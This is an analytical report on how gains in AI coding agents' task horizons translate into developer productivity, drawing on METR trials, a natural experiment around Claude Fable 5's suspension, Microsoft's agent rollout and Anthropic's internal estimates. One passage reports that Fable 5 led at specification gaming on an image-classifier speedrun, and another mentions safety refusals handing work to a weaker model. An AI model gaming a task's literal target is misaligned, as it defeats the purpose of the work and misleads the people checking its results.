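METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much these other standards matter. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. The changes were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

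The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor style, ignoring the project's standards, breaking other code, and not solving the problem.

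If maintainers rejected half of the working code at every task length, an agent with an unlimited horizon would still produce a mergeable change only half the time. The effect on the speedup would depend mostly on how much work the rejected changes needed. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, the maximum speedup would fall from 3.33 to 1.25 if the worker redid every rejected change by hand, but only to 2.35 if each one needed an hour of repairs.

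METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality.

The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. But this difference was much smaller, and statistically insignificant, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The tests clearly overstated how much of the code was usable, but they may have been a reasonable guide to how fast models were improving.

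SWE-bench Verified has since become less useful for comparing models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

Newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept the code. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades solutions on criteria written by open-source maintainers, including correctness, design and thoroughness. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch in October, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is a weighted average over the criteria,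 so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the solutions.

Comparisons between models depend heavily on the standard used. Six leading models scored between 47% and 55% on the previous version of the benchmark, but between 24% and 46% on the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Models that seem almost equally good by one standard can therefore leave very different amounts of work for a reviewer.

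In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard for an employee. This suggests that the shortfall isn't limited to open-source code.

### Whether cheaper checks could replace human review

Review limits output more as agents get faster. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time on review and the rest writing code, and keeps reviewing every change as carefully as before. By Amdahl's law, the team has to write code 2.7 times faster to double its output, but 16 times faster to quadruple it. Even if writing code took no time, its output would rise only fivefold. The team therefore gains more from finding a faster way to check the agents' work as the agents become more capable.

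Automatic tests are the easiest check to run, and they are good at rejecting code that doesn't work. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems. But tests can be too strict in other settings. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other correct ones. The larger problem for reviewers is code that passes the tests but still isn't good enough.

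Teams could turn more of their standards into automatic checks, as FrontierCode does. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the original version. That much work would make no sense for a single pull request, but a team could reuse many of the checks on thousands of them. The checks would still miss problems nobody had anticipated, and catching those is one of the main reasons to have a person review the code.

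Formal proofs could give much stronger guarantees, because a proof can establish that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Liang argues that oversight grows with the length of a task, but makes an exception for proofs for this reason. Someone still has to check that the specification describes what people want. A proof of correct behaviour also doesn't show that code is easy to maintain, or that it avoids duplicating something the project already has. There is much less evidence about proofs in everyday software work than about tests or AI review.

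AI reviewers have replaced much of the human review at He and colleagues' company, and the share of reverted changes didn't rise. But the company also had tests, and people still reviewed most changes, so the revert rate doesn't show how many defects the AI reviewers caught. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. Farrag cites a study in which AI reviewers' comments led to code changes less often than people's comments did.

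AI review may not relieve the people who remain responsible, either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. The people with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

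Outside software, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for freelance work. The judge opens an AI system's files, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept them. The Center for AI Safety still considers human judges necessary. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

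Companies can also accept more risk. *Level Up!* reports that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. At the company that He et al. describe, about a third of pull requests got no human review. Its experience is the best evidence that a company can leave that much code unreviewed for several months without an obvious increase in failures.

In Lijo's example, where a missed error took up ten hours, checking stopped being worthwhile once the error rate fell to just under 1%. The threshold is much lower when a missed error takes far more time to fix. If a review takes 20 minutes and a missed error could cause an outage that takes 1,000 hours of work to fix, skipping reviews saves time only if fewer than one in 3,000 would have caught such an error. Lijo and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go without human review,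 and that they keep track of the code people no longer read.

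## Two tests of whether a stronger model speeds up the same people

Both at He and colleagues' company and between METR's two trials, models improved while people also used AI more, got new tools and gained experience. Forecasting speedup from task horizons requires knowing how much faster the same people get when only the model changes.

Two studies from November 2026 come closer to measuring how much a stronger model speeds up people who already work with AI agents. Both compare it with a weaker model. One found almost no change in how much work developers finished, and the other found that the stronger model made people 1.8 times as fast.

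To compare such results with horizons, we can treat speedup as a power of the horizon. If the horizon grows by a factor of R, the speedup grows by a factor of R^k, where:

k = ln(ratio of the two speedups) / ln R

If k is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the speedup, and if k is 0, a longer horizon makes no difference. In METR's two trials, the speedup rose 16% to 21% with each doubling of the horizon, which gives a k of about 0.21 to 0.27. The output figures from He and colleagues' company give a k of 0.15 to 0.3. Both ranges include any gains from people using AI more or better, so the effect of the model alone could be smaller.

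### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later a US export control directive barred access to it, and customers didn't get it back until July 1. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats these 19 days as a natural experiment. The government picked the dates without regard to what any developer was working on, so the same people continued the same projects with a weaker model. Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request, and Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and whose pull requests never named Fable 5.

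Like He and colleagues, Hua subtracts the control group's change from that of the people affected, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The name for this method is difference-in-differences, and Hua's version is a regression:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if a developer merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. The term α is each developer's usual merge rate, γ is anything that affected both groups on a given day, and ε is random variation. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark pull requests by Fable 5 users before the release, during the first three days, and after access returned. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

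Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Fable 5 users named the model in 82% of their Claude pull requests during the first three days, under 1% during the suspension and 27% afterwards. Adjusting for this partial use gives an estimated increase of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0).

The comparison is noisy. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods in which nobody had Fable 5. They differed by 2.6 points, more than the model's estimated effect, though that difference could also be due to chance.

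Hua got a more precise answer from five ordinary model upgrades. Among 1,208 developers who switched to the new model, Hua compared pull requests in the week before each release with those in the week after.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in seven-day merge rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
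| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| All five together | | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

These developers chose to switch, so this isn't a natural experiment. People who switch early are probably keen users of new tools. That should make the new model look better than it is, yet the merge rate didn't rise. One of the five estimates may be too low because Claude Code had a quality problem in the days after the release of Opus 4.7.

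Developers who switched also merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This estimate covers six upgrades because it also includes the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 in February.

### What a merge rate can miss

The merge rate had little room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 94% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of developers merged all of theirs, so even a perfect model could have added only about six points. During the suspension, Fable 5 users failed to merge roughly 8% of their pull requests within a week. An effect of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would mean that about half of those would have been merged in time with Fable 5. Data from the suspension alone can't rule out an effect that large.

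The interval for the upgrades ends at +0.2 points, so new models led developers to merge at most a small share of the work they would otherwise have left unmerged. Some of that work probably went unmerged for reasons no model could fix, such as a developer changing plans. Hua also looked for effects on outcomes with more room for improvement. Developers merged about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and that share didn't change noticeably. Neither did the share of pull requests that failed an automated check.

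Merging is also a weak measure of code quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merging their own work accounted for about 95% of merges, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. Independent reviewers might have noticed an improvement in the code that the merge rate doesn't reflect.

A bigger limitation for studying speedup is that the merge rate doesn't measure time. A developer who finishes and merges the same change in half the time has the same merge rate as before. Weekly output is a better measure, but it can miss saved time that people use for design, meetings or going home early. Hua acknowledges that measuring time saved would require a randomised trial.

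Fable 5 users also had only three days with the model before they lost it. They opened about 4.8 pull requests a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension, so losing Fable 5 didn't visibly slow them down, but few could have reorganised their work around it in that time. After July 1, subscribers could at first use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, which may have discouraged them from going back to it. Work was also sometimes passed to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, as happened in one in five runs on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

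Developers may not have moved on to harder tasks either. After the upgrades, their pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files, and were no more likely to announce new features. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the work people give agents. If so, the new model could solve more of the benchmark's hard problems, but people would rarely give it problems that hard in practice.

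Hua measured gains on a benchmark, but forecasters are interested in gains in horizon. We can use release dates to roughly convert one to the other. Across the six upgrades, the new model came out an average of about 65 days after the old one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a typical upgrade multiplied the horizon by about 1.5. A 2.4% rise in weekly output then gives a k of about 0.06, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.24.

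This range overlaps the lower end of METR's 0.21 to 0.27. An exponent in METR's range would have raised weekly output by 9% to 12% per upgrade, and Hua's interval reaches 10.2%. Hua's estimates are therefore evidence against a large immediate effect of longer horizons on output, but they don't rule out the modest one that METR's trials suggest. They also cover only the first week with each new model.

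### What changed when Microsoft's engineers adopted agents

The number of merged pull requests can rise a lot when people change how they work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run from a text terminal. Engineers who started using either tool in early January merged an estimated 24.0% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have without it (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), based on a comparison with engineers who never used the tools.

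These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including an agent mode, so the 24% measures what the new tools added beyond that. It is ten times the 2.4% that Hua found for a new model.

Part of the gain could come from differences between the engineers who adopted the tools and those who didn't. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, they estimated an effect of −1.1%, so the adopters weren't already pulling ahead. But engineers could have adopted the tools just as their projects got busier. A second analysis compares each engineer's own weeks rather than different people. Compared with weeks when they didn't use the tools, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used them on three days and 50% more when they used them on five or more. But people may use agents more in weeks when they have a lot of easy changes to make, so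 the researchers treat this as an association.

The choice of tool also seemed to matter. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation. The engineers who chose each tool may also have differed.

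The lift didn't grow as models improved. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on February 5, with an estimated horizon more than twice that of Opus 4.5. We don't know how many of the engineers used it, so this is only a hint that better models added little to the gain from adopting agents. On GitHub, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5.

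Opus 4.5 may have crossed a threshold, while the next few models didn't cross another. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls having to correct earlier models in Claude Code so often that they didn't feel like a clear gain. With Opus 4.5, the first attempt was usually right for most everyday coding problems. A developer who already gets such results would notice much less benefit from a better model on the same problems. This is one programmer's experience, but it fits both the jump in Demirer and colleagues' data and the flat results in Hua's.

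### What developers ask agents to do

Everyday requests to coding agents differ from the tasks in the benchmark that separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.8. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) uses records of 4,782 sessions between developers and a coding agent from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. Half the sessions contained only one message from the developer, and a third contained at least three. The first message averaged about 31 words.

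New features and bug fixes make up 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but they made up only about 45% of developers' messages in the JetBrains sessions. Developers also asked the agent to explain how the project worked, plan a change, review code, run a command or answer a general programming question. They often switched between these kinds of request within a session, whereas the benchmark gives the agent one detailed description and scores one final result.

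A stronger model might give better answers to questions about the code without affecting the number of merged pull requests. It might also save less time when the developer has to keep supplying new information. When Slinko and colleagues split 700 benchmark tasks into up to three successive requests, the agents cost about twice as much to run but didn't solve consistently more or fewer tasks. Splitting a task also takes up the user's time, because they have to be there to write the next request.

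These records don't prove that developers give agents easy work. A developer can ask for something very hard in 31 words, and Slinko and colleagues classified requests by type, not difficulty. JetBrains users may also differ from Claude Code users. Slinko and colleagues found clearly different patterns in three public collections of sessions and concluded that no single pattern is realistic for everyone.

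### METR's pilot on a fixed task

On November 30, 2026, METR published a pilot of the kind of trial that could measure time directly. METR gave all participants the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model, usually for a particular purpose.) It randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

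The pilot avoids the selection problem in METR's second trial because METR chose the task and everybody had AI. It also measures active human time, which is what a worker gives up while using an agent, rather than elapsed time.

The 1.8 is the speedup with Fable 5 divided by the speedup with Opus 4.6. If a person without AI would need 40 hours to reach the same result, the speedup would be 5 with Opus 4.6 and about 9.1 with Fable 5. If the person would need 16 hours, the speedups would be 2 and 3.6. The ratio is 1.8 either way, so the formula for k doesn't need a measurement of how long people take without AI.

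However, a ratio of times can be very different from a ratio of results. Progress on an optimisation task often slows down once people have found the easy improvements. If progress grew with the fifth root of the time spent, participants with Fable 5 would be only 12% ahead of the others at any given moment, but the others would need 1.8 times as long to reach the same result. If progress were proportional to time, participants with Fable 5 would be 80% ahead. The value of the speedup therefore depends on how valuable the last few improvements are.

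The 1.8 could also be too low for more ambitious targets. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result with more than three hours left. They may have used that time to find improvements that people with Opus 4.6 would never have found, however many extra hours they had.

METR published the pilot as a research note. These notes get less review than METR's research posts and may not reflect the views of the whole organisation.

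### What the pilot implies about horizons

To turn 1.8 into an exponent, we need R, the ratio of Fable 5's horizon to Opus 4.6's. Fable 5 came out 124 days after Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, R is about 2.2. But Fable 5 was probably ahead of the trend, since it scored about as well on SWE-Bench Pro as Opus 5, which Anthropic released 45 days later. Adding those 45 days raises R to about 2.9.

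| Ratio of horizons (R) | Exponent (k) | Increase in speedup for each doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 2.9 | 0.55 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 16 | 0.21 | 16% |

For the pilot to match the exponent k from METR's earlier trials, Fable 5 would need a horizon about nine to 17 times that of Opus 4.6, or roughly 100 to 200 hours. If the ratio is smaller, the pilot suggests that longer horizons increase speedup more than those trials indicated. Even then, k would reach 1 only if the horizon had grown by no more than the speedup factor.

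The horizon estimates are too uncertain to choose between these rows. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if we knew that Fable 5's horizon was exactly 48 hours, R could be anywhere from nine to less than one, and k could be 0.27 or much higher. With R below one, the formula would make no sense as a measure of progress. This problem isn't going away, since Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

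A single task couldn't determine the exponent k, even with perfectly measured horizons, because the benefit of a stronger model differs between tasks. Suppose the logarithm of the time ratio typically varies by 0.5 from task to task, a factor of about 1.65. A result of 1.8 on one randomly chosen task would be compatible with an average from about 0.7 to 4.8. With R at 4, k could be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.1. An average of 1.8 over 50 tasks would narrow k to between about 0.32 and 0.52, if enough people did each task to average out differences in skill.

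The proposal *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests roughly that many. Engineers would do about 50 tasks with each new model, averaging an hour each, at an estimated cost of around $10,000 per model. Tasks as long as METR's would cost much more. At the same hourly rate, 50 eight-hour tasks with two models would cost about $160,000, with only one participant for each combination of task and model. But short tasks might not show the benefits of a longer horizon.

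METR's task was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the script and time it. By contrast, the four-hour task from earlier took 24 minutes to specify and 48 to check. The table gives the exponent with and without that checking time for three successive fourfold increases in the horizon.

| Increase in the horizon | k when checking takes 48 minutes | k when checking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
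| 3 to 12 hours | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 12 to 48 hours | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 48 to 192 hours | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Between horizons of 12 and 48 hours, the exponent is nearly twice as large if checking takes no time. The values happen to be close to what METR's earlier trials found and to what the pilot gives if R is 4. In both columns the exponent eventually falls, because the agent already succeeds so often that a longer horizon prevents few failures. A forecaster who measured k once and applied it to the next several doublings of the horizon would therefore overestimate the speedup, unless people moved on to longer tasks.

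Even a script's running time needs some checking. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked alone on a related problem, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. As the title indicates, Fable 5 led at the task and also at specification gaming, which means meeting the literal target in a way that defeats its purpose. Checking for such tricks takes a person longer than just reading the running time.

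That experiment also raises the question of whether the 1.8 understates the possible speedup. If a model can make most of the improvements alone, the people in METR's pilot may have spent hours supervising work it could have done unsupervised. Their active time would then overstate how much human time the job requires, and someone who left the agent running overnight could have a far larger speedup. If people were supplying ideas that the models lacked, the 4.4 hours would be much closer to the minimum human time required. Running the same models alone can distinguish these cases.

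### How both tests can be right

METR compared models whose benchmark scores were further apart than those in Hua's comparison. Fable 5 scored 26.6 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, the model that most of Hua's developers fell back on. If each point gave the same proportional gain in speed, METR's result would imply a gain of about 27% for Hua's comparison. Benchmark points don't convert into time this neatly, but the smaller gap probably explains part of the difference between the two results. It doesn't explain all of it, because the average upgrade in Hua's table also added about 11 points, and weekly output rose by no more than about 10%.

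The rest could come from how people spend their time. METR chose a task where a better model could help a lot, while Hua's developers did their normal work. Suppose a stronger model makes people 1.8 times as fast on a share q of their work and makes no difference to the rest. By Amdahl's law, a q of 5% makes them 2.3% faster overall, close to the 2.4% that Hua found. The upper end of Hua's interval corresponds to a q of about 21%. The two results are compatible if no more than about a fifth of the developers' time went to work like METR's task. This assumes that developers turn all the time they save into merged pull requests. If they spent some of it on other things, the limit on q would be higher.

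Users of later models describe a split like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects Fable 5.2 to be no noticeable improvement over Opus 5.5 for most purposes and still uses Opus 5.5 by default, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic also suggests Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects.

The share q can grow as people learn what a new model can do. If it rose from 5% to 30%, the same model would make them 15% faster overall instead of 2%. Hua's comparison of the weeks before and after an upgrade would miss most of this growth, and so would a suspension that began three days after the release. A fixed-task experiment can't detect it because the researchers decide what everyone works on. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign models for several months, let people choose their own tasks, and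 record what they choose and how much time they spend.

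## How much more research Anthropic gets from eight times the code

Anthropic's staff choose their own tasks and get its strongest models before customers do, so their output includes the gains from learning what a new model can do. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Code per engineer was constant through those four years, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

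Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. The factor is also an average, so a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase. And researchers do a lot besides writing code, so even eight times as much good code wouldn't give Anthropic eight times as much research.

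### From code to research

In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's figure to estimate how much more research each person produces. Kwa's model divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, research output is:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and METR used the same kind for the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. If code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so β is 0.5 and eight times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the research output.

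The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra code is a moderately good substitute for other work. Its elasticity of substitution, the measure Demirer and colleagues used, is one. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one, and high for butter and margarine.

Nobody knows the elasticity between code and other research work, so Kwa tried a range of values. For each value, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become if researchers divide their time sensibly and now produce eight times as much code.

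| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup on coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because a low elasticity implies a much larger speedup on coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code adds little by itself, but researchers code so fast that they have time for 1.7 times as much other work. At an elasticity of 2, coding is only 4.8 times faster, so researchers spend most of the day on it and do about a third as much other work as before. The extra code makes up for much of that loss.

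These two effects cancel almost exactly when code output grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's eight. If code output had grown 20-fold, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 would have raised the estimate from 3.4 to 6.0. Kwa thinks code output may have passed ten times the old level by the end of June 2026, so estimates based on newer figures will depend more on the elasticity.

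If code and other work were perfect complements, like the shoes, code output couldn't have grown eightfold. Each piece of research would need a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, researchers would gain only the half of the day they used to spend on it. They could then do twice as much other work, which would need twice as much code, and any further code would be useless. Amdahl's law also assumes fixed proportions, and it gives the same maximum speedup of two times for a job that is half coding.

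Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes up more than 17% of people's time, which in Kwa's model means that the elasticity is at least 0.5. That is at least twice the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production on GitHub. An elasticity of 0.25 would imply that Anthropic's staff code about 270 times faster and spend only 1.5% of their time on it. But the model assumes that people stop writing code when their time would be better spent on something else. If they write a lot of nearly worthless code, the elasticity could be much lower than Kwa infers.

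The estimate depends far more on how much time researchers used to spend coding. If coding took a third of their time, research output only doubled, and if it took two thirds, output quadrupled. Kwa chose one half, roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, but admits to substantial uncertainty about it.

### What the extra code is worth

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished pull requests added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is longer for the same work by that factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate falls from 2.83 to 2.1.

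Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this rise, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, which would let it become more bloated.

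Researchers also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, they have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The model already accounts for some of this code's lower value, because each extra line adds less than the one before. Kwa would deduct more only if people write more of this code than is worth their time, for example because they enjoy it.

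AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Mistakes in an internal dashboard may be tolerable, but an error in a large training run could waste a lot of computing power. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Growth in research output |
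|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Most of the extra lines are then low-stakes code, so the line count overstates how much useful code people produce. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, research output grew by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. AI help with their other work would raise that figure. If AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

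Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to this and the other estimates.

| Real increase in code | Growth in research if a third of the time went to coding | If half did | If two thirds did |
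|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (all lines count) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4-fold (adjusted for wordiness) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold (Rush's example) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they still use a few months later.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

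Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. The same error at Anthropic would reduce the fourfold gain to about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. But Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI than those developers had, so their error could be quite different.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used that survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its review that May, METR objected to the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

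A larger sample doesn't help if respondents misunderstand the question or can't judge what they would have done without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying employees who understand exactly what the different measures of uplift mean, ideally through an outside organisation.

By October 2026, the company's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

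### Why the company speeds up less than its staff

A month after staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that AI's acceleration of the company's overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. The estimate appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The gain was mainly in engineering rather than in research judgment.

These figures can both be right. Researchers also have to wait for computing power to run experiments and for other people to make decisions, and writing code faster doesn't shorten those waits. Suppose 40% of the time from an idea to a result is spent waiting for training runs and colleagues. If AI makes people four times as fast at the rest, the result arrives 1.8 times as fast. With Kwa's figure of 2.5, it arrives 1.6 times as fast.

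Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers wrote more code, just as it did at He and colleagues' company. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, since the engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. Anthropic also has far more new ideas and tools than it can follow up on.

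Choosing among those ideas takes judgment, and the models' judgment has improved less than their ability to carry ideas out. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

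To test its models' judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

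Models can already do much of a research project when its goal is clear and a program can score the result. Anthropic had a group of agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a company that wants to use such a result still has to find out why.

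When AI makes it easier to come up with ideas and set up experiments, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing the ideas and checking the results. The extra ideas still help, because researchers have more to choose from and can test the most promising ones first. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. The benefit depends on how well people can tell in advance which experiments are worth running.

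### METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The estimate doesn't depend on counting code or asking people how productive they feel. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees and that METR took no payment from Anthropic. METR's staff didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

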